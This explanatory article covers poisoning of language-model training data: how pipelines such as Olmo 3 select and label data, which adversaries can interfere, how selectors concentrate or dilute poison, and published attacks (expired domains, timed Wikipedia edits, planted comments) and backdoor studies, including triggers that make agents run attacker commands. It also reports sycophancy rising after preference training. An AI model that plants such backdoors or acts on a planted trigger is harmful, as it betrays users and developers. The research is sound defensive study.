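# Data poisoning and manipulation of how training data is selected and labelled

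## How training data is chosen, and where an adversary can interfere

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Models learn from examples, such as web pages for a language model, labelled photographs for an image classifier, or questions paired with answers for a chatbot. Anyone who can add suitable examples to that data can teach the model something its developer did not intend, such as a false claim or a habit of writing insecure code.

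Developers seldom train on all the data they could. Much of the open web is spam or duplication, every extra page takes computing time, and a small, well-chosen set of examples can train a model as well as a much larger one. Developers therefore start with a *pool*, which is all the records from which a training set may be drawn. A record is one unit of training data, such as a page, an image or a question with its answer. They then apply a *selector*, which is any rule or model used to score records and choose which to keep. A *poisoned record* is one that an adversary has supplied or altered in order to change the trained model, and it has no effect on the model if the selector rejects it. Selection therefore makes poisoning harder, but adversaries can also exploit it. An adversary who learns what the selector favours can write records to match, and one who controls the selector or the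 labels may not need to write any.

### From a web page to a training set

Commercial developers publish little about how they choose data, but some pipelines are well documented. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for nearly every stage. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a web collection from the Chinese company Meituan.

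Suppose a hobbyist publishes a tutorial on running a mail server. The hobbyist controls what the page contains and when it changes. Whether the page enters a pool depends first on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies as periodic snapshots. The Olmo developers used 104 of these snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and Meituan used snapshots going back to 2013. Each snapshot preserves the page as it was on the day of the crawl and does not include later corrections.

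Both teams then ran the saved pages through Resiliparse, a program that strips out markup, menus and advertisements and leaves the main text. Although the developer chooses this program, it works on code written by the page's author.

The next step applies fairly crude rules. Olmo's pipeline drops pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and text that a language detector does not class as English. These rules cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The developer sets the thresholds, but outsiders have some influence over what is blocked, since Meituan's blocklist incorporates public lists that other people maintain. With conventional thresholds, Meituan's rules would have kept 12.7 billion of 39.1 billion documents; with looser ones they kept 34.2 billion. Pages that a classifier had assigned to mathematics, science or code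 skipped these rules, so for something like the mail-server tutorial the topic label could matter more than the rules.

The Olmo developers then removed exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents. From each cluster of near-copies they kept the version with the latest crawl date. The hobbyist cannot control this step, since someone else's copy with a later crawl date can replace the original.

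The remaining pages are then scored for quality, and it is less obvious who controls this step. Olmo's developers trained a small, fast text model to tell examples of good writing apart from ordinary web text. The good examples included ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from the forum site Reddit, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, so forum posters and chatbot users helped define quality for billions of pages. Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 500,000 documents and trained a much smaller model to imitate its ratings on the rest, so the standard came from another company's model. Li and colleagues report that Meituan's model-based filter rejected pages mainly for garbled or fragmented text rather than for factual errors. A fluent tutorial containing one false instruction would probably pass.

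For the final mix, the Olmo developers sorted pages by topic and then by quality within each topic. They set the topic proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and comparing their test results. Within a topic, they discarded the worst pages and repeated the best. In their published example, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Training used about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with.

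Training on this mix teaches a model to continue text. Later rounds use much smaller datasets to teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, and these also include outsiders' writing. The Olmo developers had a language model rewrite Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in their intermediate training stage. The fine-tuning set that followed contained about 2.1 million examples. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of them, or around 14%, came from WildChat, a dataset that includes messages strangers typed to a different chatbot.

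Labelling comes late in this pipeline, at the preference stage. Developers take pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, and train the model towards the marked answers. The person or model that supplies the mark is the *annotator*. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), developers marked 125,000 of Olmo's pairs by a rule of thumb that counts a large model's answer as better than a far smaller model's. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from the output of 23 models. The choice of annotator affects the model even when nobody is attacking it. The smaller Olmo model's rate of sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement that merely flatters the user, more than doubled after the preference stage. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after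 training on only the rule-marked pairs.

The developer's staff run the training itself, so outsiders can reach it only by breaking in or by tampering with software the developer relies on.

### Poisoning, backdoors and clean labels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. It distinguishes this from *model poisoning*, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. A poisoned record's *payload* is the behaviour the adversary wants the model to learn from it.

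Payloads differ in how much of the model's behaviour they affect. An availability attack degrades the model's overall performance until it is of little use. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal this damage, so it is comparatively easy to notice. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on a few chosen inputs. A *backdoor* is behaviour that the trained model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the classic demonstration, from 2017, the experimenters added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the adversary's chosen class. To use a backdoor, an adversary needs access twice, once to plant the pattern in the training data and once to present it to the finished model. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs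 on which the trained model does what the adversary intended.

Changing labels is often the easiest way to teach a model a wrong association, but it is also easy to spot, since anyone who looks at a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" can see the error. In *clean-label poisoning*, every record carries the label an honest annotator would give it, and the adversary manipulates only the content. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database but antivirus tools decide its label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned records than attacks that can also falsify labels, but they require less access, so they are often the more realistic threat.

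Much of this vocabulary is older than the systems it now describes. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and a well-known attack in 2008 corrupted a spam filter. These results established that poisoning is possible, but we can infer little from them about how it affects a language model with billions of parameters whose training data has been filtered several times. Researchers have only recently begun to measure that.

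### Who might interfere, and with what access

Someone who writes for the web has the least control. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) called this route passive because the adversary places corrupted data online and waits for a crawler to collect it. Web authors need no permission to publish a page, but they normally see no scores and never learn whether any developer kept it.

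In the active route described in the same survey, an adversary sends records directly to whoever is assembling the dataset. A *supplier* is any outside source of records, and a vendor who delivers them in bulk is in a much stronger position than a hobbyist with a tutorial. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who writes both the question and the answer in each record. This supplier cannot alter the selector, the training procedure or anyone else's data, and cannot see which records the buyer kept. But the supplier can run drafts through a copy of the selector and submit only those that score well, a tactic the paper calls utility-hijacking.

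A dishonest annotator mislabels records that come from others. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) treats an annotator who can reverse the preference label on a pair of answers, but cannot edit either answer, as the most realistic case. It is unclear how easily an adversary could get such a job. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which presents an attack on image generators through their preference data, acknowledges that access to the annotation workforce is a premise of the attack, "not a verifiable fact". Other work that assumes a corrupt annotator deserves the same caution. Where the annotator is a model, as GPT-4.1 was for 125,000 of Olmo's pairs, there is no workforce to infiltrate, so an outsider would have to act through the text that the model rates.

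Users who rate a chatbot's answers are in effect annotators, though they work under no contract and are often anonymous. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that a single user with no special privileges could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. The model generated the harmful answers itself, since its outputs vary at random from one attempt to the next, and the user voted for the variants that served the attack. The attack works only if the developer trains on such votes.

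An insider who runs the selection can lower a cutoff or exempt one source from the filters. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, named the adversarial insider as one way a clean training set becomes contaminated, and discussed work in which the contractor who trains the model is also the attacker. NIST lists control of source code as a separate capability, which includes control of third-party libraries and the random number generator. An insider may not need any poisoned records. They could deliberately make a bad selection from legitimate records, and inspecting each record would reveal nothing wrong.

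Adversaries also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker can read the model's parameters, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs. (NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, for full knowledge of the system including its training data, and "gray-box" for everything in between.) These labels need some care when a selector stands between the adversary and the model, because the adversary may know more about one than the other. The supplier Ren and colleagues describe may know the selector perfectly but not the exact score a record needs to be selected, since that depends on the rest of the pool. The Olmo developers published their quality classifier, so anyone can examine how that pipeline scores text. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis argued that a defender should not rely on secrecy to protect a classifier, though they thought it less plausible that an attacker would also know every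 detail of a detector running beside it.

### Poison has to be selected before it can act

Most research on poisoning leaves out the selection step. In a typical experiment, researchers add poisoned records to a dataset and train on the result. Such experiments show what poison does once it is in the training set, but not how much of it would have got through selection. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier attacks on fine-tuning, which mostly aimed at greater potency or stealth and took entry into the training set for granted. Ren and colleagues make the same criticism of the poisoning literature more generally.

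Li and colleagues ran overtly harmful question-and-answer records through several quality selectors, making the selection gradually stricter. In general, fewer harmful records survived as the selection tightened, because they often got low quality scores. A published attack that relies on crude records may therefore well do worse in practice than in the paper. But some harmful records survived even aggressive filtering, and with one selector, on one of the two datasets, their share of the remaining data rose because the selector discarded a larger fraction of harmless records than of harmful ones. A developer who counted only the harmful records removed would miss this increase.

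Harmful records that look benign are harder to filter. On the quality scale that Li and colleagues used, these records' scores overlapped substantially with those of ordinary data, so a cutoff strict enough to remove them would also have removed much good material.

Selection still puts the adversary under a constraint that researchers could ignore in the older experiments. The record must score well enough for the selector to keep it, and it must still carry its payload. Ren and colleagues observe that these aims conflict, because rewriting a record to raise its score tends to remove the harm. Whether an adversary can achieve both depends on the selector and the payload.

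Some older defences start from a training set known to be clean and check whether new records make the model worse. Miller and colleagues contrasted this with what they called the embedded scenario, in which poison may have been present from the start and no subset is known to be free of it. A pool drawn from a decade of web snapshots looks much more like the embedded scenario.

### The arithmetic of selection

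Two measures describe how a selector affects the poison in a dataset, and both can be calculated before anyone trains a model. The *survival rate* is the share of poisoned records that the selector keeps. Li and colleagues call it the poisoning retention rate. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls it the poisoned selection rate in a study of active learning, which uses the model's own scores to choose which records go to an annotator. *Enrichment*, written E, is the share of poison in the selected set divided by its share in the pool.

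Ren and colleagues connect the two with an identity. Let the pool contain N records, m of them poisoned, and let the selector keep k. Then define:

- r = m/N, the poisoning rate of the pool
- b = k/N, the *budget fraction*, or share of the pool that the selector keeps
- S_p, the share of poisoned records that survive
- S_c, the share of clean records that survive

The selector keeps m × S_p poisoned records and (N − m) × S_c clean ones, and these add up to k. Dividing through by N gives

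b = rS_p + (1 − r)S_c.

Poison makes up mS_p/k of the selected set. Dividing that by its share of the pool, m/N, gives

E = (mS_p/k) ÷ (m/N) = S_p × N/k = S_p/b.

The selector has concentrated the poison if E is above 1 and diluted it if E is below 1. The poison's share of the selected set is r × E. This is a conversion between counts, not an empirical claim, and it does not explain why a selector over-selects or under-selects a given payload.

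Even so, it limits what an adversary can gain. At most all of the poison survives, so S_p cannot exceed 1 and E cannot exceed 1/b. Nor can poison make up more than the whole selected set, so rE cannot exceed 1 and E cannot exceed 1/r. Whichever limit is lower applies. Because of the 1/b limit, a stricter selector can allow poison to become more concentrated. A developer who keeps 15% of the pool risks an enrichment of at most 6.67, whereas one who keeps 5% risks up to 20, provided that poison is rare enough in the pool.

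A pool of 10,000 records with r = 10% and b = 15% holds 1,000 poisoned records and 9,000 clean ones, and the selector keeps 1,500.

| Poisoned records kept | S_p | Clean records kept | S_c | E | Poison's share of the selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,500 | 16.7% | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 3% | 1,470 | 16.3% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 150 | 15% | 1,350 | 15% | 1 | 10% |
| 500 | 50% | 1,000 | 11.1% | 3.33 | 33.3% |
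| 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 5.6% | 6.67 | 66.7% |

If 15% of the poisoned records survive selection, the selector is keeping poisoned and clean records at the same rate, and the training set is as contaminated as the pool. If 3% survive, the selector is filtering out poisoned records more often than clean ones, and contamination falls from one record in ten to one in fifty. If all of them survive, they make up two thirds of the training set, although the adversary supplied only a tenth of the pool. Because the selection budget is fixed, each poisoned record that gets in also displaces a clean one.

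The ratio of the two survival rates, S_p/S_c, is close to the enrichment when poison is very rare and the two rates are not too far apart. In the last row of the table, the ratio is 18, while the enrichment is 6.67. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, where poison made up 9% or 10% of the pool, the ratio was off by a median of 22%.

Real selectors have fallen at both ends of this range. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the pool held 1,488 programming records, 93 of them with insecure code, and each selector kept 223. Random selection would have kept about 14 of the 93. DEITA, which scores records for quality, kept all 93. That is an enrichment of 6.67, the maximum for that budget, and it raised the poison's share from about 6% to about 42%. IFD, which scores records for difficulty, kept none. In a separate test with false facts as the payload, another quality-based selector, AlpaGasus,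 had an enrichment of 0.17, which corresponds to a survival rate of roughly 2.6% at a 15% budget.

Enrichment can be high even when poison makes up little of the training set. With IFD keeping the top 5% of a pool, Ren and colleagues lowered the rate of false-fact poison from 10% to 0.5%. Enrichment rose from 7.04 to 12.81, but the poison's share of the selected set fell from about 70% to about 6%. Whether 6% is enough to do damage depends on the payload and the model, and can't be determined from the identity. Earlier studies have steered models with quite small numbers of poisoned records, so the number that survive selection, m × S_p, should be considered alongside the share.

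The identity counts each record once, so it needs adjusting for a pipeline like Olmo's, which repeats its highest-scoring pages. If the pages on some topic appear twice on average and the top-scoring ones appear seven times, poison that reaches the top group has 7/2 = 3.5 times its original share of that topic's data, even if the developer discards hardly anything.

The 1/b limit also depends on which pool the selection is measured from. Olmo's web selection kept about 1.2% of the documents in the raw crawl, which puts the limit near 80. It kept about a third of the documents in the deduplicated collection, which puts the limit near 3. Both figures are correct, so a reader comparing enrichment across studies has to check which kind of pool each one used.

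When selectors run one after another, their survival rates multiply and so do their budget fractions, so their enrichments multiply too. Suppose the pool again has 10,000 records, 1,000 of them poisoned. A first filter keeps half the pool but only 400 of the poisoned records, so E = 0.8 and the filter appears to be working. A second selector keeps 15% of the remaining 5,000, which is 750 records, including all 400 poisoned ones. Its enrichment is 6.67, the combined enrichment is 5.33, and 53% of the training set is poisoned.

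## Getting text through web crawlers and quality filters

Poisoned text has to reach the pool of candidate data before a selector can keep it. For web text, an adversary has to get the text onto a page, a crawler has to save the page while the text is still there, and the program that extracts the page's main content has to keep it. Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed these steps would succeed.

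### Expired addresses and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider to get chosen content into a well-known dataset. Their datasets and test models are now old, and maintainers have closed some of the gaps, so these results are historical, but later work on web poisoning still builds on them.

One attack, called *split-view poisoning*, exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, provides a web address and a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images directly. A user may therefore receive something different from what the maintainers saw when they made the list. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying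 for them, and an attacker who buys one controls what its addresses return.

Carlini and colleagues checked the domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. In 2023, control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M would have cost about $60 a year. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains, with 6.5% in a face dataset from 2010 compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year to compile, and by the day it was released, enough of its domains had expired that a buyer with $1,000 could have taken control of over 0.1% of its images.

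To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They could not change the captions, but they could replace images whose existing captions suited the attack. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the trained model mislabel a chosen image. They looked for evidence of real attacks and found none.

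The other attack, *frontrunning*, exploits timing. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots rather than the live site. If a false edit is in place when the snapshot program reaches that article, the snapshot keeps it, even if a volunteer removes it ten minutes later. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour.

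An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot, or if a volunteer reverts it before the snapshot. The expected success rate is therefore the average, over all articles, of

P(nobody reverts the edit before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit comes in time, 0 if it comes too late).

An earlier edit is less likely to miss the snapshot but gives volunteers longer to notice it. With the best balance between these risks and cautious assumptions about timing, an edit to English Wikipedia had an average 6.5% chance of getting into the snapshot. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%, and the highest figure was 25.3%. The 6.5% is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to a random article gets in than as the share of Wikipedia an adversary could poison, because rate limits and bans would stop anyone who tried to edit the whole encyclopedia. The team made no edits and estimated reversion times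 from the public edit history.

Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if any byte of the image changes, and the most popular download program can check it. The check stops split-view poisoning for anyone who turns it on, but it also discards many harmless images. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested shuffling the order of articles or holding snapshots back for review, but they do not report that Wikimedia did either.

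Neither attack can affect much of the text that developers use today. Common Crawl saves the pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain later cannot change what an old snapshot contains. Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training pool. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. An adversary who wants to poison a larger share has to place text elsewhere on the web.

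### How many documents an attack needs

Earlier studies of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to continue text, expressed poison as a percentage of the data. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach a fixed percentage, which made large models seem harder to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters.

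They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears. They measured the gibberish by perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text and high for random text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

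The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack.

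Souly and colleagues ran two further experiments on models from before 2025. In the first, they taught a half-trained model from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

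The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple payload, producing gibberish on cue, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It does not cover harmful compliance planted during pretraining, because the team tested that payload only by fine-tuning a model that could already hold a conversation. They also did not test whether a pretraining backdoor lasts through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

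Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran a study in which they placed every poisoned document directly in the training set. In its summary of the study, Anthropic argued that getting into the dataset is the harder part for an attacker, because someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer.

### Following a comment into a training set

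Graf and colleagues tried to measure this harder part. The adversary they consider posts comments automatically under other people's articles. This person doesn't know which pages a crawler will save and has no access to anyone's training, but can run the filters that developers have published. Their analysis, which they call HalfLife, breaks the chance of inclusion into three factors:

P(included) = P(the page takes a comment) × P(the comment survives extraction) × P(the page survives filtering),

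where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4% of the pages. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran Resiliparse, the extraction program the Olmo developers used, which kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. Finally, they applied Olmo's filters in order.

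| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filter | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

About one attempt in 750 succeeds. To see how much protection the filters provide, it helps to look at what each of them measures.

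### What the filters measure

Rule-based filters, often called heuristic filters, mostly compare simple statistics, such as the ratio of symbols to words, with fixed thresholds. These statistics do not depend on what the text means.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, showed how much such rules depend on format. They filled a page template with text from a simple word-chain generator. The text was plausible from word to word but made no sense overall, yet it passed the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used public training set, 91.9% of the time. Removing only the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut the pass rate to 16.4%. Removing only very common words cut it to 4.2%, while the pass rate for C4, an older web dataset, stayed at 49.2% because C4's filters have no rule about common words. The filters can also reject legitimate text. FineWeb's filters kept only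 0.3% of a sample of real technical documentation, and much of the rest was removed by a rule that requires most words to contain a letter.

The language filter in Olmo's pipeline keeps a page only if a small model estimates the probability that it is in English at above 0.65 and the page contains at least two stop words (very common words such as "the"). Only 28.1% of the raw crawl pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sampled were in English, so most of the loss at this stage probably has nothing to do with poison. An adversary who commented only on English pages would avoid most of that loss.

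The quality filter scores how closely a page resembles the examples of good writing that the developers chose. A separate classifier assigns the page a topic, and the score has to exceed the cutoff for that topic. Neither step checks whether the page's claims are true. In one test by Graf and colleagues, a page with an absurd claim about gravity scored roughly 300 times the cutoff. Other quality classifiers have the same weakness. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that the classifier behind DCLM, another public training set, scored 42.6% of a batch of technical-looking text with deliberate errors above its cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

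They found similar results for code. A published code filter kept 93.6% of files from a service that deliberately generates faulty programs and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. They also compared poisoned records from three published attacks with their clean originals, and the pass rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

All three of Olmo's filters score the whole page, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate, probably because rewriting 40 words on a page of a thousand has little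 effect on the page's score.

### What the estimate depends on

The 0.13% rate is an average over random pages, and most attempts fail because the page has no comments. Graf and colleagues compare it with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the comparison holds only for an adversary who tries every page in the crawl. They also calculate that, at this rate, reaching the threshold of 250 documents in a training set would take about 190,000 attempted comments, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

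The 250 documents in that experiment averaged about 1,680 tokens each, though, while a 37-word comment has around 50. Their payload was also gibberish, and teaching a model gibberish is different from teaching it a false claim. Neither study shows that 250 short comments would have any effect.

The true rate could be lower, partly because the 3.4% counts all pages where comments appear, including some where a stranger cannot post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) had forms that required no account. If an adversary could use only those pages, and they passed the later stages as often as the others, the overall rate would be about 0.03%.

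To avoid harming live websites, the team also tested posting only on private installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform. The estimate therefore does not account for spam protection on the server or moderators who delete comments. It also assumes that the crawler revisits the page while the comment is up.

Deduplication is probably a larger gap. The HalfLife analysis included a step that removes duplicate documents, and it made no difference to survival. This is expected in a small sample, because most copies of a page will be outside it. Across the full Olmo collection, deduplication removed three quarters of the documents. It also removed repeated passages, which would include the same comment posted on thousands of pages.

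The share of pages that gets through also depends on the pipeline. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran one sample of raw crawl pages through three sets of public filters. C4's filters kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM's 0.2%. Graf and colleagues tested only Olmo's filters. They used Common Crawl as a stand-in for AI companies' own crawlers, which may visit different pages, return more often or feed stricter filters. Companies publish too little about these crawlers for outsiders to check.

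A real adversary, however, would choose pages deliberately rather than at random. Someone who picked English pages with open comment forms, and checked beforehand that they passed the public filters, would do much better than one in 750. Graf and colleagues add that languages with little text online may be easier targets, because each planted page would make up a larger share of that text.

One real case can be compared with these simulations. Two Common Crawl snapshots that went into FineWeb contained 36 pages from a website that feeds endless generated pages to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found one of these pages in the released dataset, which is about what they expected, since their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the site's saved pages. This supports estimating how many pages survive by rerunning public filters, though the site's owner controlled whole pages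 and had no moderator to get past.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages through advertisements, but Graf and colleagues found that this text does not get into Common Crawl, at least when automated networks place the advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before any scripts run, and the advertisement arrives later, when a script in the reader's browser requests it. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

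Some crawlers run scripts, so the team revisited 10,000 of the pages with a program that behaves like a full browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading its contents. Another 5.6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser. About two thirds of this text was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code. The team did not examine sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner approves and publishes directly, so the result doesn't extend to those.

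After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four payloads in pages that had already passed every filter, then used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

| Payload | What had to survive | Survival after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
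| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product or company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes anything that depends on exact characters, including most triggers. Because it is meant to preserve meaning, it also keeps about two thirds of the biased claims. The gibberish payload behind the figure of 250 documents would almost never get through. A newer rewriting model might give different numbers, but a paraphrase that preserves a page's meaning will tend to preserve its false statements.

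### Whether the effect lasts through later training

Because claims survived rewriting best, Graf and colleagues used them to test what planted comments do to a model. They chose three pairs of rivals (two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers) and wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side of each pair. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave the answer favouring the attacker's choice a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, close to chance.

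The models came in five sizes, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. Each model then went through instruction tuning, which used clean examples to teach it to answer requests. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size at the 0.1% poison level.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
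| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the poison worked about equally well at every model size. After tuning, 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. At the lowest dose, tuning reduced the effect on the largest model from +11.2 points to +2.3. These results come from comments laid out like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily recognise. When the comments were plain prose without question and answer labels, the effect on the two largest models after tuning was +0.1 and −0.3 points. Each pair of rivals had only 20 test questions, so gaps of two or three points could well be noise.

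Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was large compared with what a commenter could plant. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If one attempt in 750 succeeds, planting that many would take nearly eight million attempts. The experiment also built each dose from only 40 different texts, so most of the poison was copies that deduplication might have removed.

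Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) had earlier found more lasting effects in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They ran their experiments in 2024 on models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and a preference stage like Olmo's.

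Three of their four payloads lasted. The gibberish backdoor fired on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and it still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. A second backdoor, which makes the model repeat its instructions and could expose confidential ones, leaked more text than a handwritten extraction prompt on every model except the smallest. False or biased comparisons also lasted, and they affect anyone who asks about the subject because they need no trigger. Harmful compliance failed because the models had never learned to give coherent harmful answers, not because safety training removed the behaviour.

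The two teams therefore disagree about biased claims, even though Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of rivals from the earlier study. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned many more comparisons, used models up to five times as large, and fine-tuned on different data. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which explains the difference.

A newer study found a backdoor that lasted through more demanding training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used three rounds of clean training, including reinforcement learning on practical tasks, to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. With 0.1% poisoned data and a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's own request,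 the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the attacker had to plant the trigger in something the agent would read, the largest agent's rate fell to 10.5%. Ordinary capability tests showed no difference between poisoned and clean models.

Hu and colleagues also tested the planted trigger at much smaller doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, and it never did so without the trigger. The exact rates are unreliable, because this was a single training run and a dose 20 times as large gave only 0.8%. The result suggests that a complex payload needs far more than 250 documents to work reliably.

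Larger models kept more of the poison in this study but less in the comment experiments. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent to use its tools without correcting the association it learned from the poison. Clean training may more easily remove a bias between two car makers, since ordinary chat data can include such comparisons, but neither team tested this. The most effective poison in the agent study was ordinary explanatory prose, which has few features that format-based filters could catch. But the team added it directly to the corpus, and neither team tracked one set of poisoned documents through both the filters and the training of an agent.

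## Attacks on the selection of fine-tuning data

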